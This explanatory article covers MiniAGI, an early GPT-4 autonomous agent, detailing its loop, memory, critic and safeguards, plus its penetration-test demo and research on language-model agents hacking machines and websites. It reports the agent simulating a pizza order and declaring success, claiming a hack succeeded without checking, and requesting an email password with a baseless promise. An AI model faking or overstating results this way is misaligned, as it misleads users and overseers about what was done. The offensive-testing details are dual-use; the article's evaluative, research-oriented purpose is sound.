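# MiniAGI: Bernhard Mueller's autonomous GPT-4 agent and its use in security testing

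## What is MiniAGI, and where did it come from?

MiniAGI is a small open-source Python program that lets OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 language model pursue a goal by running commands on the user's computer. Security researcher Bernhard Mueller published the code on GitHub in 2023. MiniAGI belongs to the first generation of autonomous agents, programs that let a language model choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between steps. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. MiniAGI does not have such broad abilities, and its name follows a naming trend from spring 2023.

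To run MiniAGI, the user types one line in a terminal, giving the program's name and then an objective in ordinary English. In the README, the introductory page of the code repository *MiniAGI*, Mueller gives the example of asking for a beautiful car, saved as an image. The program prints a sentence about what it needs to do, then the command the model has picked and the first few characters of the code, and finally "Objective achieved."

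In a longer example, the task is to write a game of Snake. The model first tries to install a software package called "numpyrandom", two names run together. It then tries the names separately, writes that one of them already comes with Python, and codes the game. The transcript shows no user input between those steps. Mueller warns in the same README that the agent may suggest harmful commands or code and may share the user's data with outside companies such as OpenAI.

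### Models, tokens and loops

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a document, then adjusted it with human feedback, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-4*. Most people met such models through ChatGPT, a web page where they type and read. Programmers can instead use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. MiniAGI uses the API, so it runs on the user's machine while the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

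OpenAI measures and bills this traffic in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words. At launch, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens sent and $0.06 per thousand received, and its context length was 8,192 tokens. OpenAI estimated that a larger version, with 32,768 tokens, could hold about 50 pages of text, so the standard version could hold about twelve.

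A model on its own only returns text, so an agent program runs it in a loop. The program sends the model the objective and some record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with the next command. The program runs that command, adds the result to the record and repeats the process until the model reports that the objective is met or the user stops it. The model retains nothing between requests, so the user pays to send the history again at every step. At GPT-4's launch prices, an agent that sent 4,000 tokens and received 500 at each step would have cost 15 cents a step, or $6 for a forty-step task.

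One of the objectives in Mueller's README is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The tester looks for the services a machine is running, guesses which might be vulnerable, tries something, reads the output and tries again. This process is close to an agent loop. The field's chronic shortage of staff, which Happe and Cito (2023) point out in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, was also a practical reason to automate it.

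People learning to hack practise on hacking challenges, which are systems or puzzles deliberately made vulnerable. Hack The Box is a well-known supplier of them. *End-to-end hacking with language models* (2024) describes a project from the summer of 2023 in which a researcher connected GPT-4 to a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with hacking tools, and had it work on Hack The Box challenges. Someone solving a challenge knows in advance that there is a way in, unlike with a real target, and this difference matters when judging any agent.

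### Bernhard Mueller

Mueller had been finding security flaws in software for many years before he wrote MiniAGI. His archived profile at OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, describes him as "an uncertified software security specialist". The profile, *User:Bernhard Mueller*, lists security advisories going back to 2007, including later ones on Microsoft SQL Server, IBM Director and Cisco's call-management software.

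In early 2016, Mueller began volunteering as a project leader and author of OWASP's Mobile Security Testing Guide. He is listed first on its author page, Mueller and Schleier's *Frontispiece*. The guide is now called the Mobile Application Security Testing Guide. OWASP describes it as a comprehensive manual for testing mobile apps and for reverse engineering, which means finding out what a program does without its source code.

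His other well-known project is Mythril, which analyses smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain, and many control money, so a bug in one can be worth a lot to whoever finds it first. HackerNoon's *Introducing Mythril* argues for such a tool on the grounds that errors can go unnoticed for months in a live contract with public source code, and that many of the thousands of other contracts have no published source.

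Mueller presented the method in *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and Real Profit*, a conference paper from his time at the blockchain company ConsenSys. Mythril relies mainly on symbolic execution. It runs a contract with symbols in place of actual inputs, collects the conditions under which each path would occur, and uses a solver to check whether any real input could satisfy the conditions for a dangerous path. The paper's abstract, *Smashing Smart Contracts*, also lists static analysis and control-flow checks, and describes the mix as "pragmatic".

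The security profession recognized his work. The Pwnie Awards' *The 2018 Pwnie Nominee For Most Innovative Research* (2018) credits the smart-contract work to him, and InfoconDB's *Bernhard Mueller*, a conference biography, lists two nominations for research awards and one win, which was for his work on mobile security, according to Mueller and Schleier. He had also experimented with language models before 2023. In an interview with Sherlock (2025), the smart-contract security firm that he later joined, he said he first tried AI auditing in the early days of GPT-3, the model family before GPT-3.5.

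### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as Guzman reported that day in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (2023). The first widely used agents appeared within three weeks. Toran Bruce Richards, an Edinburgh developer who ran a company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub on 30 March, according to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, released BabyAGI a few days later. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* dates it to 2 April, and Ecosyste.ms' *yoheinakajima/babyagi* lists the repository as created at 00:40 UTC on 3 April, when it was still 2 April in Seattle.

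Auto-GPT gave a chatbot the ability to keep working toward a goal and to take actions. Its project page, *Auto-GPT*, describes a program that "chains together LLM [large language model] 'thoughts'" to achieve whatever goal the user sets. A ChatGPT user who wanted a market survey had to read each answer and then ask the next question. Auto-GPT asked the model the follow-up questions automatically, and it could also run code and use the internet. By default, it waited for the user's approval before each action. A "continuous mode" removed that check, but the documentation advised against using it.

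BabyAGI's contribution was a task list. Nakajima had noticed people treating ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. According to *babyagi*, an early copy of its README, the resulting script takes the first task from a list, has the model complete it, stores the result in a database, and then creates and reorders tasks based on that result and the overall objective. Kahn noted that the first version wrote out an answer to each task but did not act on any of them; other developers built the versions that did. The name came from a friend who had seen Nakajima's post on Twitter.

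The programs attracted attention out of proportion to what they could do. Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars (roughly, public bookmarks) on GitHub on 21 April, less than a month after its release, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. Sequoia, a venture capital firm with reason to be keen, still thought it unclear how useful the agents were for real tasks. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both programs and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Fast Company Middle East reported the complaint that agents lost track of what they had already done and got stuck in loops.

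The alarm was partly about money, since a program that calls a paid service in an endless loop can run up a large bill overnight. Kahn also raised the risks of cyberattacks, fraud and automated misinformation, which all follow from letting a model write and execute code. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told him that such agents were potentially much more powerful than language models alone and might be hard to control, though he too ranked runaway charges first among the immediate risks.

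### A smaller agent

Mueller's program simplified this idea. The repository's one-line description, preserved in a fork of *MiniAGI*, is of a "minimal general-purpose autonomous agent" that can "analyze stock prices, perform network security tests, create art, and order pizza". Mueller wanted one robust prompt, a few tools and a short summarised memory instead of a growing set of task lists and databases. This makes MiniAGI easier to study than larger agents, because more of its behaviour has to come from the model rather than the surrounding software.

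The final version of MiniAGI's README dates from between 19 April and 14 June 2023. One of its examples analyses daily Bitcoin prices up to 19 April, so Mueller ran it on that day or later. The repository last received changes on 14 June, according to What's Trending in AI's *mini-agi* (2026). The first version of the code may date from a little before 19 April. Active work on MiniAGI ended within three months of GPT-4's release.

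MiniAGI found a modest audience. By June 2026 its repository had 2,904 stars, 312 forks (copies made by other users under their own accounts) and 16 contributors, according to What's Trending in AI. BabyAGI had 21,445 stars when Ecosyste.ms recorded them, about seven times as many. Stars measure curiosity more than use, and in the spring of 2023 anything with "AGI" in its name attracted curiosity easily. At least one later project, Ecosyste.ms' *SimpleAGI*, lists MiniAGI as its inspiration.

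### GovernGPT and other errands

Mueller joked about the period's ambitions in one of the README's objectives, which gives the model the role of GovernGPT, "a benevolent AI that aims to completely take over the world", and a budget of $1,000. (Someone else had given a version of Auto-GPT, named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity.) The model begins with a web search for "world political environment". It then generates a plan that treats alliances with major powers as crucial, and a request for the user's help in establishing relations with the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. When the user agrees, the model supplies the names of the four leaders and suggests official channels, embassies or international conferences. The user types "Contact Joe Biden". The published transcript ends as the reply begins to introduce options for the user to try.

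Mueller cut parts of this run, so the published version does not show everything the program attempted. The only command in it is the web search, and by the end the agent is responding like a chatbot and leaving the governing to the human. The plan failed because the agent could not reach a head of state with a search engine and a Python interpreter, and the model could offer only general advice instead.

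More modest tasks show the same gap. When told to find itself an online job, for example, the model chooses to summarise content for websites, writes a script to email potential clients, and then asks the user for an email address and password.

The Bitcoin analysis uses future prices in its averages, a worse problem than the one Mueller notes in his heading for it in the forked copy, "works but keep in mind that TA is nonsense". TA is technical analysis, the reading of trading signals from past prices. The price file listed the newest day first, and the model's code worked down the table in that order, so the five-day average it shows for 15 April is the mean of the prices from 15 to 19 April, including four days that had not happened yet. For 19 April, the only day on which a signal would have been useful, the two exponential averages that the code compares are identical, and the code counted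 the tie as "sell".

In another example, which Mueller headed "it cheated on this one", the model was asked to order a salami pizza and wrote code for an ordering service. When the service turned out not to exist, the model wrote a function that simulates ordering a pizza, ran it, and reported that it had accomplished the objective.

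## How does MiniAGI turn an objective into actions?

The simulated pizza order was treated as a success because the model's output reported success, and MiniAGI's code does not check such reports. The model's output determines the next action and when to stop, while the code only runs the commands and keeps the record.

### One cycle

MiniAGI repeats the same steps in the same order:

1. It assembles the context, which is the text about earlier steps that the model will see.
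2. It puts the context and the objective into a fixed prompt and sends the prompt to the model.
3. It splits the reply into the model's reasoning, a command, and the command's argument, such as the code to run or the words to search for.
4. It prints the reasoning, the command and the beginning of the argument on the screen. If the user has to approve actions, it waits for an answer.
5. It runs the command and collects the observation, which is whatever text comes back, such as program output or an error message.
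6. It stores the action together with the observation and updates a running summary of the task.

If the user has switched on the critic, an extra model call then comments on the recent actions before the next cycle begins.

Even without the critic, a normal cycle needs two calls to a language model, one for the decision and one for the summary. The user can choose a different model for each job, so GPT-4 can make the decisions while the cheaper GPT-3.5 writes the summaries.

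### The prompt

The prompt first states that the model is an autonomous agent and names the operating system it is running on, because Windows and Linux use different commands for many ordinary tasks. The objective comes next, then the context, the list of commands, the required format, some rules and a set of worked examples. In one example, the reasoning is about skills and interests, and the command stores a thought. In another, the command searches for websites. Language models tend to continue patterns in the prompt, so including a few correct replies makes another correct reply more likely.

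Each reply must start with a short piece of reasoning between one pair of tags. The name of the command follows between a second pair, and the argument goes on the next line. The order matters because a model writes from beginning to end, so the reasoning it has already written can influence which command it picks. The *MiniAGI* README lists this technique as a feature called "chain-of-thoughts".

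The rules tell the model to send exactly one command, not to repeat earlier commands, and not to search the web for facts it already knows. Python code must end by printing something, because MiniAGI captures only what the code prints. A script that calculates an answer without printing it produces an empty observation.

MiniAGI splits a reply into its parts with a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. If the tags are missing, or if the model puts a space between the reasoning and the command, the search fails and the code raises an `InvalidLLMResponseError`. MiniAGI has not run or stored anything at that point, so the main loop can ask the model again.

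Some faulty replies get past this check. The pattern treats everything after the first command's closing tag as the argument. If the model breaks the rule and sends two commands, MiniAGI runs the first with the second, tags included, as part of its argument. With Python code, the likely result is a syntax error, which the model reads in the next cycle. Models also often wrap code in triple backticks. MiniAGI deletes the backticks but leaves the word "python" that often follows the opening ones, which also causes an error.

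### The commands

Most of the model's options are in this table.

| Command | Argument | What MiniAGI does |
|---|---|---|
| `memorize_thoughts` | A plan or some reasoning | Stores the text in memory |
| `execute_python` | Python code | Runs the code and returns what it prints |
| `execute_shell` | A line for the operating system's command line | Runs the line and returns the output |
| `web_search` | Search words | Searches DuckDuckGo and returns the results |
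| `ingest_data` | A file or web address | Returns the text, or a summary if the text is long |
| `process_data` | A question, a vertical bar, then a file or web address | Asks the model the question about the text and returns the answer |

Two more commands let the model speak to the user and end the run.

The README's examples mostly use `execute_python` and `execute_shell`. Together, they can do nearly anything a person could do by typing at the same computer, so a short list of commands is enough for drawing a car, building a website or attacking a server. MiniAGI runs the Python code inside its own process, so data that one command loads is still available to the next. In the Bitcoin example, the script that calculates the exponential averages uses a price table from an earlier step without reloading it.

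The two data commands handle documents of different sizes. `ingest_data` puts the text itself into the agent's memory, where space is limited. `process_data` makes a separate model call with more room for the document and stores only the answer in memory. MiniAGI splits the `process_data` argument at every vertical bar, so a question that contains one produces an error message about multiple input files.

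When a command fails, MiniAGI usually returns the error message as the observation and carries on. If the model invents a command, MiniAGI likewise returns "Unknown command" and the command's name. This would now happen in the README's Bitcoin example, where the model opens the price file with `read_file`, a command that the later code does not have. Mueller evidently recorded his examples with different versions of the program, so not all of them are a reliable guide to the final one.

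The basic design outlasted MiniAGI. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a newer agent with a 100-line core loop and one tool, the command line. Like MiniAGI, it finds its commands by searching the model's text, although programmers could by then use function calling, which makes a model return its chosen command in a structured form.

### Memory

MiniAGI keeps a summary of the whole run and includes it in each new prompt, along with as many recent steps as will fit in full. Including every past action and observation would be the simplest way to give the agent a memory, but a few long web pages or program outputs would have filled GPT-4's original context length.

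MiniAGI uses ThinkGPT, a Python library that adds memory and summarising functions to language models, for storage. When it starts, MiniAGI reads two length limits. The item limit caps the length of each stored observation and of the running summary, while the context limit caps the total length of everything about earlier steps that goes into the prompt.

After a command runs, MiniAGI counts the tokens in the observation. If the count exceeds the item limit, the summarising model shortens the text. According to the *ThinkGPT* library's documentation, this method splits the text into chunks, summarises each one and combines the results. MiniAGI then stores the observation and a record of the action as one entry. It also sends the old summary and the new entry to the summarising model, which writes a replacement summary.

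When the next cycle begins, the summary goes into the context first, along with any comments from the critic. Recent entries fill what remains:

**tokens for recent actions = context limit − tokens in the summary − tokens in the criticism**

Suppose, for illustration, that the context limit is 4,000 tokens, the summary takes up 800 and the criticism 200. If entries average 400 tokens, the remaining 3,000 tokens hold the last seven steps in full, and anything earlier appears only in the summary. MiniAGI also allows at most 32 entries, but in this example that limit would matter only if entries averaged fewer than 94 tokens, or about 70 words.

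The item limit has to be well under half the context limit. If it were 2,000 tokens in the same example, a full-length summary would leave at most 2,000 for recent actions. An entry with a full-length observation would not fit, because it also contains the action, which MiniAGI doesn't shorten. The agent might then lack a complete record of even its latest step.

The formula also leaves out the instructions, the list of commands, the worked examples and the model's reply, which all have to fit within the model's limit along with the context. MiniAGI does not count its headings or the line breaks between entries either. *ThinkGPT* warns that separators add tokens which the library ignores, though in practice these are very few.

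Repeated summarising is more likely to cause trouble. The summarising model shortens a long program output when MiniAGI stores it and again when MiniAGI adds it to the running summary. Every later step rewrites that summary within the same amount of space, however long the task becomes. Any of these rewrites can drop an exact file path, a version number or the wording of an error. A rewrite can also introduce a mistake that persists, because each new summary starts from the previous one. If a summary wrongly records that the agent has already tried something, the rule against repeating commands discourages the model from ever trying it.

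The original entries remain in ThinkGPT's store, and the library can search them by topic. However, MiniAGI retrieves only the most recent entries, so once a step is too old to fit, the model cannot get the details back.

### The critic

The critic is a second prompt containing the objective, the same kind of context that the agent receives, and text instructing the model to evaluate the agent's recent behaviour. MiniAGI adds this evaluation to the end of the next context. The critic cannot block or run commands, so its comments affect what happens only if the model acts on them.

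Users have to switch the critic on. Mueller writes in the README that it "may improve accuracy" but adds API requests. At GPT-4's launch prices, a critic that read 4,000 tokens of context and wrote 200 would have cost about 13 cents a cycle. Over forty steps, it would have added more than $5 to the $6 or so spent on decisions. The critic's output also takes up memory. In the example above, removing its 200 tokens would make room for an eighth recent step.

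The README doesn't compare runs with and without the critic, and none of its transcripts shows a comment from one. The critic probably brings a modest benefit at most, because MiniAGI sends its prompt to the same model that chose the actions. If that model is wrong about how a piece of software works, it will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the result. The critic also has no information that the agent lacks. If a summary has dropped an important line from a program's output, the line is missing from both prompts.

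A review of this kind could still catch mistakes visible in the record. For example, the pizza order appears in the log as simulated, and a model whose job is to find fault might object to that. The reversed dates in the Bitcoin analysis would be harder to catch, because the critic would have to notice the order of the rows and work out how it affects an average.

Some newer agents use a separate model for this job. OpenHands, a coding agent, has an experimental critic that estimates how likely the agent's work is to succeed and labels the problems it detects. A low score can make the agent revise its work automatically. A separate model may also miss problems, but it is less likely to miss the same ones as the agent.

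### How the Snake example corrects itself

In the Snake example, the model first runs `pip install pygame numpyrandom`. Pip is the standard installer for Python packages, and pygame is a package for writing games. `numpyrandom` runs together the names of NumPy, a mathematics package, and `random`, which generates random numbers.

The README omits the observations, but pip reports an error when it cannot find a package, and MiniAGI would have stored that error with the command. In the next cycle, the model's reasoning mentions "the numpyrandom typo", and it tries `pip install pygame numpy random`. `random` is part of Python, so pip has nothing to install for it. In the third cycle, the model's reasoning reflects this, and instead of installing anything it runs a short script that imports all three modules and prints a message. It then starts on the game.

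GPT could correct the package name because the next prompt included both the failed command and its result, and GPT's general knowledge of Python was enough to identify the mistake. MiniAGI has no special code for fixing package names. A model that had to write the whole program in one reply would not have had that result to work from.

The example is less impressive as planning. The visible start of the game's code imports pygame, `random` and a standard system module, but not NumPy, so the agent apparently spent two failed steps on a package the game did not need. The second failed step probably installed nothing, since pip normally looks for every package on the line before installing any. If the imports in the third step worked, pygame and NumPy were probably already on Mueller's computer. The transcript stops once the model has begun writing the game, so it does not show whether the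 game ran.

### Safeguards

When a user starts MiniAGI directly from a terminal, its shell commands run with that user's permissions. They can read, change or delete any file the user can, including private documents and stored login keys, and they can install software and connect to other machines. Auto-GPT's settings template disabled local shell commands by default and restricted file operations to one folder, but MiniAGI's `ingest_data` command opens any path the model gives it.

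Even an ordinary task can expose files. In another of the README's examples, Mueller asks for a website about cute cats, using pictures in the current folder, and the model puts the site online with `python -m http.server 8000`. Unless a firewall blocks it, any computer that can reach the machine can then download every file in the folder. Mueller started MiniAGI from the program's own folder, where his installation instructions also place the settings file, which usually holds the user's OpenAI key.

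User approval is the most direct protection. In two of the transcripts, MiniAGI pauses so the user can press Enter to perform the action or type feedback to abort it. The other transcripts, including the penetration test, don't show this pause, so Mueller either ran those sessions without the approval step or cut those lines.

Approval also protects the user less than it seems to, because MiniAGI shows only the first 64 characters of an argument. For the Snake game, that covers the import lines and the first few letters of a setting for the window size. If a later line deleted the user's files, the user would not see it before approving. To see the model's full reply, the user has to turn on a debug setting. Even a fully visible command can be hard to judge. `pip install pygame numpyrandom` looks harmless, but if someone had registered a malicious package under the mistyped name `numpyrandom`,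 pip would have downloaded it and could have run its code.

Mueller's warning about privacy applies to most of what the agent reads. MiniAGI has to send OpenAI the text of any long file it summarises, as well as the user's answers. In the online-job example, the model generates a request for an email password, with an assurance that the credentials "will not be stored". That assurance had no basis, because MiniAGI stores the results of its commands and includes them in later prompts.

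The user can also run MiniAGI in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system. The language list in a fork of *MiniAGI* includes a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building such a container, and the directory AI Agent Store describes the Docker setup as optional. Inside a container, a bad command can normally damage only the container's own files and any folders the user has shared with it. But the container needs an internet connection to reach OpenAI, and with Docker's usual settings the agent's commands can also use that connection to contact other computers.

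## What happened when MiniAGI was told to hack a computer?

In one of the README's eleven examples, Mueller gave MiniAGI the network address of a machine and told it to carry out a penetration test. The address was of a kind that works only inside a private network, so the target was probably his own machine.

The seven-sentence objective in *MiniAGI* requires the agent to look for vulnerabilities with tools and manual analysis, search the web for information on particular services if necessary, and use only commands that finish quickly. The agent must create a demonstration exploit for each vulnerability and, if it gets in, a file with a given name on the target. It must finish with a report of at least 500 words on its methods and results.

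Requiring the file makes sense because the agent can create it only by gaining some control over the target, and anyone with access to the machine can check for it in seconds. Hacking challenges often use a similar test, a secret text called the "flag" that a player can read only after breaking in.

### The run

The published transcript has six actions. MiniAGI first uses Nmap, a standard scanning tool, to list the target's network services and their versions. It then attacks vsftpd, a file-transfer server, with a ready-made exploit from the widely used Metasploit collection. The model's stated reason is that it "cannot use interactive commands", meaning programs that wait for someone to type.

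Mueller cut the next part of the run from the transcript. When it resumes, the agent is trying to exploit a known flaw in Samba, which shares files between computers. According to the model's output, this attempt failed. The agent then tries distccd, a service that spreads the work of compiling software over several machines. The transcript doesn't show the result, but this attempt evidently failed too, because the agent moves on to another service without having created the file.

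The last service is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. It is already listening on the network and accepts commands from anyone who connects. MiniAGI connects, sends the command to create the file, declares the objective achieved and writes its report. The README includes only the report's opening words.

MiniAGI therefore kept going after at least one failure without any visible help. But the step that worked needed no exploit, because the machine was already open.

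### A practice machine from 2012

The README does not identify the target, but the target's services closely match those of Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one). The security company Rapid7 released it for training in June 2012. Its announcement, *Introducing Metasploitable 2!* (2012), describes the machine as "an even better punching bag for security tools".

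The scan in Rapid7's *Metasploitable 2 Exploitability Guide* found thirty open ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections. According to the guide, nearly every service behind them gives an attacker a way into the machine. The guide lists all four services that MiniAGI attacked.

| Service | MiniAGI's run | Rapid7's guide |
|---|---|---|
| vsftpd | Tries a backdoor in version 2.3.4 | Same version and same backdoor |
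| Samba | Tries a known flaw and reports failure | Same service, but a different weakness |
| distccd | Tries a known flaw; no result shown | Same flaw and same Metasploit exploit |
| Listening shell | Connects and sends an instruction | Open shell on the same port |

The vsftpd backdoor strongly suggests that the target was a practice machine, most likely Metasploitable 2. An unknown intruder added the backdoor to the program's source code, and it became public knowledge soon afterwards, so a machine still running that version in 2023 was very likely vulnerable on purpose. Mueller could also have used a different practice machine or built his own.

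If that was the target, MiniAGI's failures probably came from the way it used its tools. Rapid7's guide shows the vsftpd and distccd attacks both working on Metasploitable 2, with exploits from the same collection. Each exploit opens a session in which the tester types commands. MiniAGI runs a command, waits for it to finish and reads the output, so it has no good way to type into that session. An attack may have worked without the model being able to use the result. The listening shell avoided this problem because it needed only one line of text.

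### Did MiniAGI break in?

It probably did. Rapid7's guide shows that anyone who connects to the listening shell on Metasploitable 2 gets the powers of root, the administrator account with full control of the machine, so an instruction to create a file there should work.

However, the transcript doesn't show anyone checking for the file. Creating a file this way normally prints nothing, so the model had no direct confirmation when it declared success. The agent could have checked with one more short command, but it apparently didn't, since Mueller marks no cut between the connection and the declaration.

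The model's own declaration of success adds little evidence that it completed the task. In the pizza-ordering run, it declared success twice, although the order was only simulated. Both reports included this fact, but a user who checked only whether the task was marked complete would have wrongly expected a pizza.

Mueller tried again under the heading "for real this time", which survives in the fork of *MiniAGI*, and told the agent to order from Uber Eats. The model installed a software kit for Uber Rides, the company's taxi service, then decided to ask for an Uber Eats access key. Mueller had no key and stopped there. The agent had no working connection to a pizza service in either run. It faked the order in the first and asked the user for help in the second, so a user could not have predicted the second run from the first.

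The hacking run is better evidence than the simulated pizza because the transcript shows the decisive action. MiniAGI could have achieved a quick success by creating the file on Mueller's own computer, but it sent the instruction to the target.

Even if the file was there, the agent completed only part of the task. The visible steps include no web search and no exploit written by the model. Mueller had also asked for an exploit for each vulnerability, and there would have been dozens to find on Metasploitable 2. The agent treated the file as the end of the task. A client who paid for such a test would learn about one way into the machine and perhaps three other suspicious services.

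The README doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. It also doesn't specify whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 made the decisions. Mueller published the pizza failure along with the successes, which suggests that he wasn't hiding bad results, but he wasn't running an experiment. The hacking task is the README's only security example, and Mueller's interview with Sherlock gives no results from his early AI auditing experiments.

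### Tests that counted successes

Other people were building similar agents in 2023, and some measured their results. Happe and Cito connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine in a simple loop. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had to gain root access, a task called privilege escalation. It routinely succeeded, usually by listing the programs the account could run with administrator rights and then misusing one of them to open a root shell.

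Happe and Cito ran the script tens of times because single runs were unstable. The model would fixate on one aspect of the system and miss others, as inexperienced human testers do. It occasionally tried to run a nonexistent file called "exploit.sh", presumably because files with that name are common in security write-ups. A single transcript, like the one in Mueller's README, could therefore show a better or worse run than usual.

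They also asked Auto-GPT to plan a test of a company that had agreed to take part. Auto-GPT produced a standard plan and collected staff email addresses from the company's website as possible targets for phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages). It then declined to scan the network or send any messages. MiniAGI's transcript contains no refusal, and refusals were rare with the GPT-3.5 script. OpenAI's safety training evidently did not reliably prevent this kind of work.

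The researcher who connected GPT-4 to Kali Linux in the summer of 2023 had more mixed results. GPT-4 solved two of seven Hack The Box challenges, and was close to solving a third when the researcher stopped the run by mistake. All seven were rated "easy", and the researcher chose them from a catalogue of about 300. A challenge counted as solved if GPT-4 succeeded at least once, and it solved none reliably. GPT-4 chose the commands, but the researcher approved each one before it ran, as a safety measure.

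In the project's recorded success, GPT-4 took over a Windows 7 machine using EternalBlue, an exploit that leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017. The session cost $2.40. In one typical failure, the model found the right vulnerability, attacked it incorrectly, concluded that it was not exploitable and moved on. MiniAGI may have done the same with vsftpd and distccd.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. They built websites with 15 vulnerabilities in an isolated environment and set a specific goal for each one, such as stealing private user data. They did not tell the agent which vulnerability to look for. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal within ten minutes, regardless of its own assessment.

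Given five tries at each of the 15 vulnerabilities, GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 11 and GPT-3.5 on one. Fang and colleagues count a single success as enough because an attacker needs to get in only once. The success rate per attempt is more relevant to a company that wants a dependable tester, and GPT-4's was 43%, or 32 of 75 attempts. The agent also looked for flaws in about 50 real websites, chosen by the researchers because they seemed old and poorly maintained, and found one flaw.

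Their agent had more help than MiniAGI. It could control a web browser, and it had six documents about web hacking and detailed instructions that encouraged it to try different strategies and follow promising ones through. Removing components cut GPT-4's success rate from 73% to as low as 13%. MiniAGI can search the web, but it has a general-purpose prompt and no security documents, so it would probably have scored closer to 13% than 73% on the same websites.

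Other researchers can't easily check these numbers, because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts and documents for safety reasons and offered details only on request. Happe, Kaplan and Cito criticised this secrecy in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) and published their own code, test machines and logs. Their agent is also the most similar of these to MiniAGI. It runs a single loop in which the model can either run a command or test a password.

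The researchers built twelve types of Linux machine, each with one vulnerability, such as a weak password or a badly configured scheduled task. A script created a fresh machine for each run and destroyed it afterwards. The agent had up to 60 steps to gain root access. In the standard setup, its context limit was about 8,000 tokens, roughly that of the original GPT-4. The table includes newer models because the researchers revised the paper after it first appeared in 2023.

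| Attacker | Machines taken over, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a plain history of commands | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a running list of facts | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best result with hints | 10 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, across setups | 2 to 6 |
| Llama 3, across setups | 0 to 4 |
| Professional tester | 9 |
| Professional tester, with hints | 11 |
| Two existing automated tools | 1 and 2 |

The human comparison is rough because it rests on one tester with seven years' experience, who had about five minutes per machine and recognised one root password from an earlier machine. The gap between the model and the older tools is large enough to remain despite these problems. Those tools follow fixed rules, while a model can, for example, read a document on the machine and notice a password in it.

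The running list of facts is the feature most relevant to MiniAGI. After each command, Happe and colleagues' agent made an extra model call to merge the new output into a short list of what it knew about the target. This doubled GPT-4-Turbo's score in runs without hints. MiniAGI keeps a similar running summary, so the result supports Mueller's choice to use a second model call for memory, even though such summaries can lose details. However, Happe and colleagues asked specifically for facts relevant to privilege escalation, whereas MiniAGI has to summarise any kind of task.

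### Familiar challenges

A model can solve a well-known challenge by reproducing an answer from its training data. Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues at OpenZeppelin, a smart-contract security company, ran into this problem in 2023 when they tested GPT-4 on Ethernaut, a series of 28 smart-contract hacking puzzles. They pasted in the code for each puzzle, asked whether it contained a vulnerability, and sometimes asked follow-up questions.

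GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved 19 of the 23 puzzles released before then but only one of the five newer ones. On one of the newer puzzles, it invented a vulnerability and wrongly stated that an attacker could not take over the contract. Wakabayashi and colleagues thought GPT-4 probably did well on the older puzzles because its training data included published solutions.

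Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, even with a sample of only five puzzles. GPT-4 solved 20 of the 28 puzzles overall. If a puzzle's age made no difference, GPT-4 would have had only about a 1.5% chance of solving at most one of the newest five. However, the newer puzzles may have been harder, and the test cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity.

The result also applies to GPT-4 in 2023, not to language models in general. Xiao, Killian and colleagues later tested much newer models on real smart contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The models produced exploits worth $4.6 million in total.

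Mueller's demonstration has the same weakness as the older Ethernaut puzzles. If the target was Metasploitable 2, both it and instructions for attacking it had been public for nine years when GPT-4's training data ended. The model could have gone from vsftpd to Samba to distccd because the scan results suggested it, or because its training data included many accounts of people doing so. The Hack The Box challenges that GPT-4 solved also had public write-ups.

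Remembering known attacks is still a useful skill in security testing. Happe and colleagues cite interviews in which professional testers said they spent most of their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure settings. But some knowledge from training data applies more widely than the rest. A model that knows how Metasploit works can use it on many machines, while remembering the solution to one practice machine may not help with the next.

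Happe and colleagues built their machines from scratch to rule out memorised solutions. The techniques were still public, but the training data could not have included a walkthrough of those machines. They also describe another study by Fang's group, in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given a detailed description of each one, and 7% without the descriptions. MiniAGI's prompt had no such description, but the model may have learned one in training for a machine as famous as Metasploitable 2.

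## What did Mueller build and say about AI in security afterwards?

In September 2025, a little over two years after the last changes to MiniAGI, Mueller released Hound, an agent that looks for security flaws by reading source code. Mueller's paper *Hound* (2025) doesn't mention MiniAGI, so the only clear connection between the two programs is their author. They share some problems, especially how to retain information over a long investigation.

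### How Hound reads code

A large software project does not fit into one prompt, and a flaw may depend on lines in several files. A function that pays out money might be safe only because a different contract checks who is calling it. A model that reads one file at a time can easily overlook a missing check.

Hound starts by cutting the files into slices called cards and recording the exact position of each one. A model then draws graphs of the system. The nodes stand for things such as functions, user roles or stored values, and the edges between them stand for relations such as "calls", "writes" or "guarded by". The first graph always covers the overall architecture. The model chooses the other graphs to suit the project, so one might trace how money moves and another might show who has permission to do what. Nodes also carry short notes with the model's observations and assumptions.

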